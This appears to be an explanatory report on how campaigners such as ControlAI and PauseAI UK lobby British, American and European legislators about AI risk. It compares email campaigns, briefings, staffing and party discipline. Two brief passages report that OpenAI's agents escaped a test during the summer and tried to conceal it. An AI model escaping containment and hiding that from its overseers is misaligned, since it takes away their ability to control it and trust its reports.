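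One participant, who had never written to or met an MP before, found the process surprisingly easy. PauseAI UK supplied a draft email and explained which entrance to use and how such conversations usually go. The MP agreed to the requested day and met three constituents from Oxford together. They had expected about ten minutes and got 45. The MP seemed to agree that AI development needs guard rails, but often had different concerns. The MP had not yet read the open letter and did not promise to sign it, but signed it later.

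The visit went well when measured against the four steps from a meeting to a decision. The office granted contact, the MP was at least sympathetic, and a public act followed. But one case can't show how often that happens. The participant described the visit to like-minded readers and told them how to donate to PauseAI UK, and volunteers whose green cards went unanswered have less reason to write about their visits.

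That signature is the clearest known result of the campaign. Ministers do not appear to have proposed a liability law since. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed weak liability rules among the gaps in British law, but it had plenty of reasons to do so without PauseAI UK. Lawyers had been asking for several years who is liable when AI causes harm. According to the barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court, an expert group published a legal statement on the question that summer because few cases had yet reached the courts.

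### How many emails it takes to win a supporter

The only published estimate of what template emails about AI achieve in Britain concerns ControlAI's campaign. The Effective Altruism Forum assessment by lgonza and a co-author reports that ControlAI's British subscribers had sent over 10,000 emails by May 2026, and estimates that these led to about 5 to 10 of the 125 signatures on ControlAI's statement. That is one signature for every 1,000 to 2,000 emails and only 4% to 8% of the total, although ControlAI has told its supporters that their messages helped to win the signatories.

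If each email takes a minute, winning a supporter takes volunteers between 17 and 33 hours in total. MPs' offices then have to spend time replying. The three Oxford constituents probably spent less than 17 hours between them to win their MP's signature. Comparing one reported success with the average for a whole campaign makes the meeting look better than it should, but it still suggests that a meeting is worth trying for volunteers who can get one.

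The estimate is weak for several reasons. Both assessors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and has ControlAI staff among its founders. They disclose this, and say that ControlAI could comment on a draft. Their range also depends on judging why particular politicians signed, which the politicians themselves may not know. Some would have signed anyway. Others may have agreed to a briefing because constituents had written, and if the assessors credited the briefing, they underestimated the emails' effect.

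The average is also a poor guide to the effect of one more email. Ten thousand emails come to about 15 for each MP, but they surely arrived unevenly. The first email about AI from a constituent in Cumbria could matter more than the fiftieth from one in Cambridge. "Over 10,000" is also a minimum, so the number of emails per supporter could be higher. The figures fit the view that template emails rarely win a signature on their own, but they are too rough to support much more than that.

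### The Big Ask

Mass letters have preceded a major British law at least once. In May 2005, Friends of the Earth launched the Big Ask, with help from Radiohead's singer Thom Yorke, to demand a law binding the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions. According to lgonza, around 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and 412 MPs, 64% of the House, signed an early day motion, a formal statement that almost never leads to a debate or a vote. The government announced a Climate Change Bill 18 months after the launch, and the bill became law in November 2008.

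The table compares the Big Ask with ControlAI's emails. The ratios are rough, since one campaign counted people and the other counted emails.

| | The Big Ask | ControlAI's emails in Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | About 200,000 people wrote | Over 10,000 emails |
| Average for each MP | About 310 writers | About 15 emails |
| What supporters did | 412 MPs signed an early day motion | 5 to 10 politicians signed a statement, by the assessors' estimate |
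| Messages per supporter | About 485 writers, if letters won every signature | 1,000 to 2,000 emails |
| Staff of the organisation | About 120 to 150 | 9 to 15 |

The Big Ask looks at least twice as efficient as ControlAI's campaign, but it asked less of MPs. An early day motion commits an MP to very little, and MPs sign many of them. ControlAI's statement says that superintelligence would threaten national security, and signing it could embarrass an MP whose colleagues think that claim is far-fetched.

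The Big Ask also had advantages that AI campaigns lack. With about 310 writers in an average constituency, most MPs must have noticed it. Over 100 organisations joined the wider coalition, compared with the four civil society groups behind the Hassabis letter. By 2005, most politicians already accepted that climate change was a serious problem, so campaigners could concentrate on the remedy, a binding national climate law, which no country had yet passed. The Conservatives, under their new leader David Cameron, wanted to look green and backed the idea of a bill, so Labour ministers risked being outdone if they refused. The main parties have not competed in this way over AI.

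Britain could also limit its own emissions without a treaty. In that respect, PauseAI UK's liability campaign resembles the Big Ask more than its demand for a worldwide pause does, although the liability campaign has far fewer supporters.

Even for the Big Ask, the order of events doesn't prove that letters produced the law. Ministers had other reasons to act, and the campaign also had celebrities, professional lobbyists and a large coalition. Zero Hour, a later climate campaign with over 75,000 registered supporters, has used pressure from constituents since 2020 to win the support of 192 MPs and 54 peers for a Climate and Nature Bill. Parliament has still not passed the bill.

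## Paid briefings and cross-party groups at Westminster

ControlAI wins most of its supporters in Parliament by sending an employee to talk to them. Leticia García Martínez, the policy adviser who leads this work, has written two long accounts of it.

### From a cold email to a signature

The campaign began with no contacts in Parliament. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) recalls that she first approached politicians with a known interest in AI. This was slow, so she also began writing to others. When people didn't answer, she wrote again, because a reply often depends on which email is at the top of the inbox at the right moment. She says nobody got angry and some thanked her.

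Politicians who agreed to meet got a briefing of about 45 minutes. She estimates that 80 to 85% of them were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from occasional use of chatbots, so she started with the basics. Because a lobbyist has little authority on whether AI could cause extinction, she introduced that risk by showing them a 2023 statement instead of asserting it herself. In the statement, Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies called reducing the risk a global priority, and she let the politician read the signatories' names. She then explained that developers train AI systems instead of writing them line by line, and so understand little of how they work. She argued that AI should have to meet safety standards before the public uses it, as bridges, medicines and aircraft do. As evidence that voters care, she brought newspaper articles and a poll by YouGov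 and ControlAI in which 87% wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release.

Some politicians suspected that AI executives talk about extinction to attract investors. One thought that a company's board would stop any project that became too dangerous. A member of staff told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes.

She then asked for a signature and an introduction to a colleague. Politicians who sign ControlAI's statement note that prominent people have called extinction risk a priority, agree that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and ask the government to regulate the most powerful AI. In her later article for ControlAI, García Martínez writes that the MPs and staff who first saw this text all said nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". Politicians did sign it, but the sentence about extinction commits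 them to less than the one about national security, because it only reports what other people have said, which is true whether or not those people are right.

ControlAI then encourages its supporters to speak and act in public. Browne (2026), a former defence secretary, argued in a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI that no state has an interest in anyone building a technology nobody can control. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, another signatory, opened a House of Lords debate on 8 January 2026 by calling superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). In March, eleven MPs backed an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's help, that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that ControlAI also drafted Alex Sobel's superintelligence bill.

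Public acts like these can achieve very little. Lord Goldsmith signed ControlAI's statement in November 2025. In September 2026 he asked the government what it was discussing with other countries about the dangers of superintelligence. A Foreign Office minister replied 17 days later, listing existing cooperation on research and testing but mentioning no talks about a treaty (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

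### How the list grew

By 5 May 2026, 125 politicians had signed, according to the assessment by lgonza and a co-author. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two Houses, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, and about three of its staff worked on the British campaign. About 48.5% of the politicians who were not already supporters when they met ControlAI went on to sign.

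The sources differ on when the campaign started. García Martínez dates the first briefings to September 2024 and systematic ones to November, while the assessors count from December. The campaign averaged nearly eight signatures a month over the assessors' sixteen months, or just over six if counted from September.

The 48.5% success rate excludes everyone who signed by email or before a meeting began. If ControlAI met 140 to 160 people who had not yet signed, about 70 to 80 of them signed. The other 45 to 55 signatures must have come some other way, and the assessors attribute only 5 to 10 to template emails. Colleagues probably persuaded many of the rest.

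That would fit García Martínez's account of how the campaign grew. The first supporters were the hardest to win, because nobody wanted to risk going first. Growth from about 10 supporters to 40 or 50 was steady and came from one briefing after another. After that, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and MPs who saw people they trusted on the list were more willing to meet. More constituents were also emailing their MPs through ControlAI's website, which she thinks made the issue more prominent. She treats the emails as one of several causes, along with deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress.

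The table combines ControlAI's own figures with press reports. Its sources include ControlAI (2025), a series of social media posts, TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* (2025), and a progress report by ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti (2026).

| Date | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Mid-May 2025 | About 25 (a third of the 70 or so politicians briefed) |
| Early November 2025 | 85 |
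| 11 November 2025 | 90 |
| Early December 2025 | Over 100 |
| End of January 2026 | Over 110 |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 |
| 30 July 2026 | More than 125 |

Growth was fastest in the second half of 2025, which supports her account of the early phases. But early in 2026 she wrote that the message was spreading "faster and faster", and the list then grew by fewer than 15 names in about three months. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still gave the number as more than 125 in July, as did the August version of ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*. ControlAI does not appear to have published a higher count by December. It may have already won over the politicians who were easiest to persuade, or its staff may have turned to other work, such as the bill. Some of the 32 have probably also left office, since Scotland and Wales held elections two days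 after the May count.

Constituents began emailing in larger numbers at about the time the list grew fastest. The emails may therefore have indirectly won more support than the 5 to 10 signatures suggest, by making MPs more willing to accept a meeting. But news coverage of AI was also increasing in those months, so the timing alone doesn't show that the emails had this effect.

A shorter list of signatories from September 2026 is probably better evidence of progress than the original statement, which only asks the government to regulate, as Labour had already promised to do. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, signed a letter asking Andy Burnham to back Sobel's bill and seek an international agreement. They want a ban that the government opposes.

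### Comparison with eight other campaigns

lgonza and their co-author set out to discover whether 125 signatures is a lot. They compared ControlAI with eight British campaigns:

- Zero Hour
- Results UK, an anti-poverty charity
- the People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on EU membership
- the Big Ask
- the Conservative Environment Network
- the Net Zero Scrutiny Group of Conservative MPs
- a Greenpeace drive for pledges from voters
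- a pro-Palestinian pledge for local councillors

They concluded that ControlAI was among the fastest and most efficient.

The table lists the three campaigns easiest to compare with ControlAI. The assessors call Zero Hour the closest in structure at one point and Results UK the closest at another.

| | Supporters | Time taken | MPs per month | Staff working on Parliament | Main method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
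| ControlAI | 125, including about 46 MPs | 16 months | About 3 | About 3 | Staff briefings |
| Zero Hour | 246, including 192 MPs | About 5½ years | About 3 | 1 to 2 | Pressure from constituents |
| People's Pledge | 87, all MPs | About 12 months | About 7 | 3 to 5 | Public pressure and local referendums |
| Results UK | More than 375 members of cross-party groups | 40 years | Not comparable | 6 to 8 | Running cross-party groups and events |

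The assessors count about 45 new supporters a year for Zero Hour, roughly half ControlAI's rate. ControlAI's lead comes entirely from peers and members of the devolved legislatures. The two campaigns recruited MPs at the same rate, though Zero Hour had fewer paid staff and relied on its registered supporters. This is encouraging for volunteers because it suggests that constituents can recruit MPs about as quickly as professionals can.

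ControlAI did have the harder subject. When Zero Hour began, Parliament had already passed the Climate Change Act and adopted a net zero target, whereas most politicians had never heard of superintelligence. The assessors are right to credit ControlAI for that, and for starting without contacts. But it had wealthy supporters. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* names Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn among its backers.

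The comparison with Results UK is much less informative. Joining a cross-party group commits a politician to almost nothing, so the group's 375 members are not the same kind of supporter as ControlAI's 125 signatories.

The assessors, who have ties to ControlAI, end by recommending that donors fund it. They compare how fast campaigns recruit, which favours ControlAI because it ignores what the campaigns achieved, although their choice of well-known and fairly successful campaigns doesn't obviously favour it. The Big Ask ended in an Act of Parliament, and the assessors themselves call the People's Pledge's contribution to constitutional change a much bigger success than anything ControlAI has achieved. Their figure for the share of all parliamentarians ControlAI has signed up, about 8.9%, also appears to be too high. It seems to include the 32 signatories from devolved legislatures but leave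 those legislatures' other members out of the total. Including them brings the figure down to about 7.5%.

### Who signs, and what critics say

Politicians who agree to a 45-minute meeting about the dangers of AI are not typical. ControlAI wrote to far more people than it met and has not published how many refused or never replied, so its results do not show that half of all MPs would sign if briefed.

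ControlAI accurately describes its supporters as cross-party, but the parties are very unevenly represented. Its public list in May 2026 named 44 MPs. Thirteen came from the Scottish National Party, Plaid Cymru and the Greens, which together won 17 seats in 2024. Another 25 were Labour, about 6% of the party's MPs. The rest were three Conservatives, two MPs from Northern Ireland and one Liberal Democrat, though many more Conservatives signed in the Lords. As with the Hassabis letter, support is strongest in small parties, which have no ministers whom their support could embarrass and little influence over government policy.

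ControlAI has concentrated on backbenchers and peers, and AI companies on ministers. A long list of backbenchers could still influence a minister, but it is useful only for that purpose.

The most direct criticism of the message is that it is too certain. A briefing by the House of Lords Library, which serves peers of all parties, says experts have identified theoretical ways people could lose control of AI, but that the likelihood and impact are uncertain. ControlAI's signatories agree that superintelligence "would" compromise security, but "could" might be easier to defend. In January 2026 the government told the Lords that people still dispute what superintelligence means and whether it is achievable, according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). That answer looks dated now that the prime minister has called, in November, for an international agreement.

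Others think caution about AI does harm. California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* contrasts the campaign with the view of the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote in 2023 that slowing AI down "will cost lives".

Campaigners who want regulation for other reasons also compete for ministers' attention. On 1 December 2026, Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) urged the prime minister to deal with discrimination, privacy and people's right to a remedy when AI harms them. Breese (2026) reports in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government has struggled to agree on which risks its rules should cover. Open Rights Group's letter did not attack ControlAI, but a minister could satisfy one set of campaigners while ignoring the other.

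### All-party parliamentary groups

An all-party parliamentary group (APPG) is an informal group of MPs and peers from different parties who share an interest in a subject. It can invite speakers, hold meetings in Parliament and publish reports. It has no official status, so it can't introduce a bill, summon a witness or require ministers to answer its recommendations.

Parliament doesn't fund these groups, and many rely on an outside organisation to act as secretariat, arranging meetings and often drafting reports. A group must declare money or help worth more than £1,500 a year from any one source. Since 2024 foreign governments may not provide or pay for a secretariat, though companies and lobby groups still may. According to mySociety's *APPG Register Changes*, a trade association and a charity were paying a consultancy between £22,501 and £24,000 in 2025 to run the group on disability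 equipment for a year, and another group declared £10,000 from Pennon, a water company. The public can see from these declarations who is paying, but the rules don't stop a sponsor from influencing which subjects and speakers a group chooses.

The main cross-party group on AI, APPG AI, dates from 2017. Its brochure, *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes it as "the only permanent, authoritative voice" in Parliament on AI, although select committees also examine the subject. The group promises at least six evidence sessions a year, and safety is one of its eight themes. Sessions in the first half of 2026 covered nuclear fusion, zones for data centres and Britain's dependence on American technology. Yann LeCun, a leading AI scientist who has long dismissed fears that AI could cause human extinction, was one of five witnesses in APPG AI's *AI Horizon Scanning*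 (2026).

The All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence has a 20-member advisory board. Thirteen members come from companies and professional firms, including Meta, BT and Deloitte, and two come from organisations that work on the risks of advanced AI, the Future of Life Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI. The group's secretariat is the Big Innovation Centre, which advertises in *All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence (APPG AI) Secretariat* that it gives clients "access to the relevant people". But three of the group's six officers have signed ControlAI's statement, so companies' access hasn't kept them from worrying about extinction.

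A newer group on data centres registered in February 2026 to support economic growth and examine energy and planning problems, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data Centres APPG*. Neither group concentrates on superintelligence, and ControlAI has recruited signatories directly rather than through an APPG.

For a volunteer, the most useful part of an APPG is its list of members. Ruth, the invented chemistry teacher, can check whether her MP belongs to the AI group. If so, she can skip the introduction and ask for something specific, such as a session on testing models before release.

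### What a constituent adds to a briefing

García Martínez had given more than 150 briefings by February 2026 and knew most of the objections in advance, while Ruth would be giving her first. But her MP's office has a reason to answer Ruth that doesn't apply to a campaign group. García Martínez brings polls and press cuttings to meetings because politicians engage more readily with a subject when they think it matters to their constituents, and Ruth is herself evidence that a local voter cares.

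Ruth could therefore ask her MP to accept a briefing instead of trying to brief the MP herself. This is a much smaller request than a signature, and a curious but busy MP can easily grant it. It also spares Ruth from answering technical questions. She could write again afterwards to ask what her MP intends to do, which a politician may find harder to ignore than a reminder from a lobbyist. None of this helps with peers, who have no constituents and make up about half of ControlAI's signatories at Westminster.

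PauseAI UK has combined the two kinds of lobbying. It asks its members to email their MPs, and it helped an MP prepare for the Commons debate on AI safety in December 2025. That MP opened the debate and thanked two people from PauseAI, according to Westminster Brief's transcript. ControlAI now invites volunteers to join local Citizens Chapters.

Nobody has measured how much emails from constituents add to the effect of a briefing. ControlAI could start by checking in its own records whether the MPs it briefed were more likely to sign if constituents had already emailed them. A better test would be to choose MPs at random, ask supporters in their constituencies to write before the briefing, and compare the results with those for other MPs. lgonza and their co-author plan to study volunteers who use ControlAI's methods, partly to find out how much of the group's success depends on its own staff.

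## Staff and expert support in the offices of members of Congress, MPs and MEPs

After a briefing, someone in the office has to check whether the claims were true, and then write a question, an amendment or a bill. Members of Congress have far more people to do this than MPs or MEPs, which affects whom a visitor meets and how heavily the office relies on what the visitor tells it.

### Staff numbers and budgets

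The American figures in the table come from the Congressional Research Service's *Members' Representational Allowance* (2026) and *Congressional Salaries and Allowances* (2025). The Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority (IPSA) sets MPs' budgets. Its *Consultation on the framework for setting MPs' budgets* gives the amounts for 2026–27, and its *Board Member Statutory Auditor Candidate Pack* (2025) puts the number of MPs' staff at 3,500. The number of MEPs' assistants comes from Euronews (2024), and the budget per MEP is the 2026 total published by the Council of the European Union (2025), divided by the 720 MEPs.

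| | US representative | US senator | MP | MEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Up to 18 permanent, plus up to 4 part-timers, paid interns and others | No fixed limit, usually several dozen | About 5 | 3 or 4 assistants |
| Yearly budget | About $1.93 million on average, for staff and all other office costs | About $4.66 million on average, for staff and all other office costs | £276,540 for staff, or £296,080 in London | About €380,000 for staff |
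| Residents for each member of staff | About 43,000 in a full office | Varies widely by state | About 20,000 | About 180,000 |

The average House office spent about $1.37 million on pay in 2025, or 71% of its allowance. At recent exchange rates, that is more than three times the staffing budget of an MP outside London. The true gap is wider, because the British budget also covers employers' pension contributions, which the House pays from a separate account.

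British offices have the most staff per constituent, which helps with casework but does little for policy, because a small constituency doesn't reduce the number of bills and subjects an MP has to follow. House offices usually divide those subjects among several legislative assistants in Washington, while district staff handle casework. Senators can afford even more specialists. The Senate's formula includes $677,100 for legislative help, enough for nearly ten legislative aides at the typical salary of $68,210 reported by the Congressional Research Service (2024), although senators may spend the money differently.

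In Britain, caseworkers outside London are the largest group of MPs' staff, according to IPSA's *Provisional staffing budgets for 2026-2027* (2026). The staffing budget outside London has risen by 77% since 2019–20. But casework has grown too, so probably only a small share of the extra money has gone to policy work, and one researcher may have to cover subjects ranging from farming to AI.

MEPs generally handle less casework and more technical legislation. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2019), they must spend at least a quarter of their staff budget on accredited assistants, who are based at the Parliament, and may spend the rest on local assistants in their home country. MEPs can also share an assistant.

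MPs' staff are poorly paid, and many are new to the job. *Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority and Members*, a parliamentary answer (Nichols, 2026), gave their median pay as £30,900, including part-timers, and their annual turnover as 20.8%. Half of those in post in March 2026 had served less than 528 days, so they had started since about September 2024. The July 2024 general election explains much of this. IPSA made redundancy payments to 2,023 people who had worked for MPs before it (IPSA, 2025). Even without an election, an office of five can expect to lose about one person a year, so a campaigner who has briefed a researcher may soon have to brief a replacement.

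Neither the House nor the European Parliament appears to publish a comparable turnover rate. About 25 years ago, Democrats on a House committee blamed low pay for high turnover. House allowances have not risen since 2023, although prices have.

### Research services and other experts

Legislators can also call on experts who work for the whole legislature, and Congress has by far the most of them. The Congressional Research Service answers questions from members and their staff and has a budget of $136.1 million for 2026. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes and also assesses new technologies, has $811.9 million. Its reports can take many months, and committees request most of them, so it is little help to an aide who needs an answer this week. A bill that the House Appropriations Committee approved in May would cut the Government Accountability Office's funding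 by nearly a quarter, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Branch* (2026).

Committees have their own staff, who know their subject better than most personal aides do and help decide which bills get a hearing. The majority party controls most of these jobs. When the majority changes, campaigners have to get to know many new committee aides.

Outside funders pay for fellowship programmes such as TechCongress, which place engineers and scientists in congressional offices for about a year. The fellows bring knowledge that an office could rarely afford to hire. But some of the funding has come from donors who worry about catastrophic risks from AI, so a fellow isn't always a neutral judge of a campaigner's claims.

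Westminster's equivalents are smaller. Specialists in the House of Commons Library confidentially answer questions from MPs and their staff and publish impartial briefings. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology writes short summaries of research for both Houses. Each select committee has a few staff, and MPs can use part of their staffing budget to pay for a pooled research service.

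MPs can get some Library briefings without asking, such as Rough's on AI safety, published on 12 October 2026. It covers biased training data, the use of AI in cybercrime and weapons development, and the possibility of losing control of AI. Rough also describes the escape of OpenAI's agents that summer, including their attempts to conceal it. She treats superintelligence as hypothetical and reports continuing debate about whether it is possible and whether people could control it. An MP who read the briefing after meeting ControlAI would learn that the escape happened, but also that experts disagree about what more powerful systems would do, which the Library can't settle.

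In the European Parliament, MEPs can turn to the Parliament's research service and to committee staff. The Panel for the Future of Science and Technology, a group of MEPs, commissions longer studies. Each political group also employs advisers who follow particular committees and help work out how the group should vote. These advisers are often the most useful people for an MEP's assistant to ask, although their advice reflects the group's politics.

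### Who meets visitors in London and Washington

At Westminster, campaigners usually meet the politician. Only 14 of García Martínez's 140 first briefings for ControlAI were with staff alone. In the United States, lgonza and a co-author report that a team equivalent to 1.2 full-time employees met 18 members of Congress and staff at more than 90 congressional offices in about nine months. A member took part at fewer than one in five of those offices, even if all 18 members belonged to them.

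Including peers somewhat inflates the British figure, because they get no budget for staff and most have to attend meetings themselves. But about 59 of the briefings were with MPs or their offices. Even if all 14 staff-only meetings had been with MPs' offices, about three-quarters of the MPs would still have attended in person.

In Washington, the aide who covers technology may know more about AI than the member does and will probably write the member's briefing notes, so being given a meeting with an aide is not a snub. Aides also seem easier to meet. ControlAI's American staff reached about eight offices per person per month, compared with a little over three meetings per person per month in Britain, though the British team also spent time on debates and amendments.

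The disadvantage is that the aide then has to persuade the member, so the second of the four steps becomes two. An MP who hears the case in person can agree to sign or to ask a question before the visitor leaves. But if no researcher is in the room, the MP may be the only one who remembers what they promised.

A volunteer like Ruth, the invented chemistry teacher, will probably speak to her MP if she gets a surgery appointment. An American constituent who visits a congressional office will more often meet an aide, so it helps to bring a page that the aide can pass on. A volunteer who wants to reach an MEP can also start with an assistant. The European Parliament publishes assistants' names unless their safety requires otherwise (*MEP staff*).

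### One technical briefing in three offices

A campaigner might tell the offices of a US representative, an MP and an MEP about the escape from OpenAI's test, and ask for a law requiring companies to contain and monitor such tests.

In the US House, a legislative assistant would probably be the first to hear a constituent's proposal on AI risk. The assistant could ask the Congressional Research Service what existing law requires, and ask committee staff whether a similar bill already exists. If the member liked the idea, lawyers in the House's Office of the Legislative Counsel, which has a budget of $18.7 million, would draft a bill for free. The member could introduce it within weeks, but the chair of the committee that received it could then ignore it.

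The MP would probably hear the briefing in person. A researcher could confirm the escape described in Rough's briefing in a few minutes, and ask a Library specialist whether British law covers such tests. The MP could then put a written question to a minister, which takes only a few lines. Parliamentary clerks would check that the question followed the rules, and they can also help an MP put an amendment into the right form.

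A backbencher usually needs a lawyer or a campaign group to help write a long, technical bill, because the government's expert drafters work for ministers. Alex Sobel had help from ControlAI even with his amendment on emergency shutdown powers. Such help gives the group a lot of influence over the wording, and an MP with one overworked researcher may struggle to notice a badly drafted clause.

In the European Parliament, an MEP's assistant would often meet the constituent, then consult the research service and the political group's adviser. The assistant could draft a question to the Commission straight away, but an amendment would have to wait until the Commission had proposed a relevant law. The amendment would be more likely to succeed if the MEP sat on the responsible committee or was the rapporteur, who drafts the Parliament's position.

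### Whether outside briefers help or create dependence

García Martínez argues that briefings are more valuable because British politicians and their small teams have no time to look for technical papers. She quotes an American advocate, writing under the name Mass_Driver, who found similar knowledge gaps in Congress. In December 2024, people in at least five offices were surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. A few months later, a director of a congressional district office asked for material explaining what a data centre is.

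These examples support her point about ignorance, but they weaken the idea that thin staffing causes it. Congressional offices have several times as many staff as MPs' offices and better research services, yet they still lacked basic facts. The examples also predate the incidents of summer 2026, so aides may know more by now. In Britain, money may not be the only limit on staffing. Most MPs underspend their budgets, and only about a third expected to use more than 95% in the year before the latest increase, according to the *Independent Parliamentary Standards Authority*. But 5% of this year's budget outside London is about £14,000, less than half the median salary, so an MP can underspend and still be unable to afford another researcher.

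An office that knows little about AI will also struggle to notice when a visitor is wrong, and companies can send many more visitors than campaigners. Mass_Driver counted 299 federal lobbyists at Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon in 2024, more than one for every two members of Congress. Those lobbyists worked on many subjects besides AI, but ControlAI had only the equivalent of 1.2 people.

lgonza and their co-author examined the published records of British ministers' meetings from late 2024 to the end of 2025. At the department responsible for AI, meetings with industry outnumbered those with everyone else by 8.7 to 1. Google and its AI company DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while everyone outside industry had 28 combined. Ministers have civil servants to check what companies tell them, and meeting businesses is part of their job. Backbenchers have much less help, but they don't have to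 publish their meetings, so it isn't known whether companies dominate those too.

Academics offer parliamentarians an alternative to the expertise of companies and campaigners. In July 2026, the charity Sense About Science brought researchers to Westminster for Evidence Week. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026), two of them told parliamentarians that Britain hosts about 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%. They proposed that Britain join countries such as Canada, France and Japan to develop the next generation of advanced AI.

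ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, so an MP who met both ControlAI and the Oxford team could hear well-informed arguments for different policies. The MP would still need political judgement to choose between them. A Commons committee published conclusions close to the Oxford team's the day after the team's briefing, but the briefing almost certainly came too late to influence them.

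Outside briefers can be useful, but they can also leave an office dependent on them. The risk is greatest when a legislator hears from only one side and nobody checks the claims. Factual claims are easy to check, since an MP's researcher can email the Library and a congressional aide can call the Congressional Research Service. Forecasts about superintelligence are harder to check because experts disagree, so an MP does better to hear from people on different sides than to ask for a single answer.

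Ruth can help by bringing her sources and suggesting that her MP's researcher ask the Library about them. If her claims hold up, the MP can repeat them to a minister with some confidence. It is better for Ruth to hear about any mistake from the researcher than for her MP to hear about it from the minister.

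## Party discipline and the government's control of votes

Suppose Ruth's MP, a Labour backbencher, has checked her claims and wants to vote for an amendment requiring tests of AI models before release. Ministers oppose the amendment, so the party's whips will tell the MP to vote against it. Labour MPs nearly always follow such instructions.

### Instructions, rewards and penalties

The whips send MPs a written instruction, also called the whip, and underline each vote according to its importance. The Institute for Government's *Whips*, a guide from a London think tank, lists three grades:

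- One line: the party asks MPs to attend but doesn't require it.
- Two lines: MPs must attend unless they have permission to be away. Whips rarely use this grade.
- Three lines: attendance is essential, and whips rarely let anyone miss the vote.

Parties don't publish the voting instructions they give their MPs. Websites that label MPs as rebels have to infer a party's line from how most of its MPs voted, as Ayes and Noes' *Opposition motion* (2026) does for a welfare vote in November. Constituents can look up how their MP voted, but they can't always tell whether the MP defied an instruction.

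Ministers have the least freedom, because the convention of collective responsibility requires them to support the government's position or resign. Much the same applies to parliamentary private secretaries, the unpaid MPs who assist ministers. Keir Starmer's government had 93 ministers in the Commons. If Andy Burnham's is about as large, nearly a quarter of Labour MPs couldn't vote for Ruth's amendment and keep their ministerial posts.

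Whips have less power over backbenchers, but they advise the prime minister on promotions and allocate the better offices. They can give a disobedient MP dull duties or, in serious cases, "remove the whip", which means suspending the MP from the parliamentary party. The MP then sits as an independent and can't stand for the party at the next election unless the party restores the whip. Labour suspended seven MPs in July 2024 for voting to abolish a limit on child benefits, and four more a year later.

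Labour's party discipline is harsher than it used to be. According to Cowley's *Rebel Rebel*, Tony Blair's government didn't suspend a single MP over a vote in ten years. Cowley thinks the 2024 suspensions discouraged rebellion for a while, since no revolt involved more than ten Labour MPs until April 2025.

On a free vote the whips give no instruction, and even ministers can vote as they like. Parties mostly reserve free votes for matters of conscience, such as assisted dying. Ministers have given no sign that they plan to offer one on AI.

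### The government's hold on the timetable

An MP can propose an amendment on testing AI models only if it fits the subject of a bill already before the House of Commons, and the Speaker doesn't select every amendment for debate. Ministers decide what the Commons debates on most days, apart from limited time for the opposition and for backbenchers' own bills and debates. The simplest way for ministers to avoid a vote on testing is therefore not to introduce a bill about AI.

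Ministers can also limit how long MPs spend on a bill. In June 2026 they proposed such a limit for a national security bill, and the Commons agreed by 233 votes to 94. Labour MPs cast 231 of the 233 votes in favour (UK Parliament, *National Security (State Threats) Bill*, 2026). The Institute for Government's *The legislative process* (2022) criticises this control for putting speed ahead of scrutiny.

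### How often members vote against their party

According to Philip Cowley, who has counted rebellions by MPs for almost 30 years, at least one Labour MP defied the whip in 45 of 515 votes, or about 9%, in the session from July 2024 to April 2026. That is low, but it is the highest rate since 1945 for the first session of a newly elected single-party government. The median revolt involved four MPs, and the most common size was one. Seventy-three Labour MPs rebelled at least once, and even the most frequent rebel, Richard Burgon, did so in fewer than 5% of votes.

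Apart from revolts over welfare, only one revolt involved more than 20 MPs. In January 2026, 26 Labour MPs voted against regulations that gave the police more power over protests at life-sciences sites. The regulations still passed. The revolt got little media coverage, but pressure groups had run a large write-in campaign. It is the best recent sign that letters can help persuade government MPs to defy the whip, although Cowley doesn't show that the letters caused the revolt.

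Cowley measures unity with the Rice index, the percentage of a party's voting members on one side minus the percentage on the other. A united party scores 100 and an evenly divided one scores 0. Labour averaged 97.3, so in an average vote about 98.7% of its voting MPs were on the same side. That average covers all 515 votes, including free votes, in which the whips give no instructions. Labour's score fell to 9 in one vote on assisted dying, so the party was even more united in whipped votes than the average suggests.

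The usual measure of party loyalty in Congress is the party unity score from CQ Roll Call, a publisher of congressional news. It is the percentage of votes in which a member sided with their own party, counting only votes in which most Democrats opposed most Republicans. Party averages in recent years have mostly been around 90% or higher.

MEPs can formally abstain, so Simon Hix, Abdul Noury and Gérard Roland devised an index of a group's voting unity that counts abstention as a third option. If *T* is the number of a group's MEPs who take part and *M* is the number who make the most popular choice (yes, no or abstain), the index is (*M* − ½(*T* − *M*)) ÷ *T*. It equals 1 when everyone makes the same choice and 0 when the group splits equally three ways. In the 2014–2019 Parliament, the two largest groups scored a little over 0.9, while one Eurosceptic group scored about 0.5. The balance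 of parties has changed a lot since then, so these figures are only a rough guide to the present Parliament.

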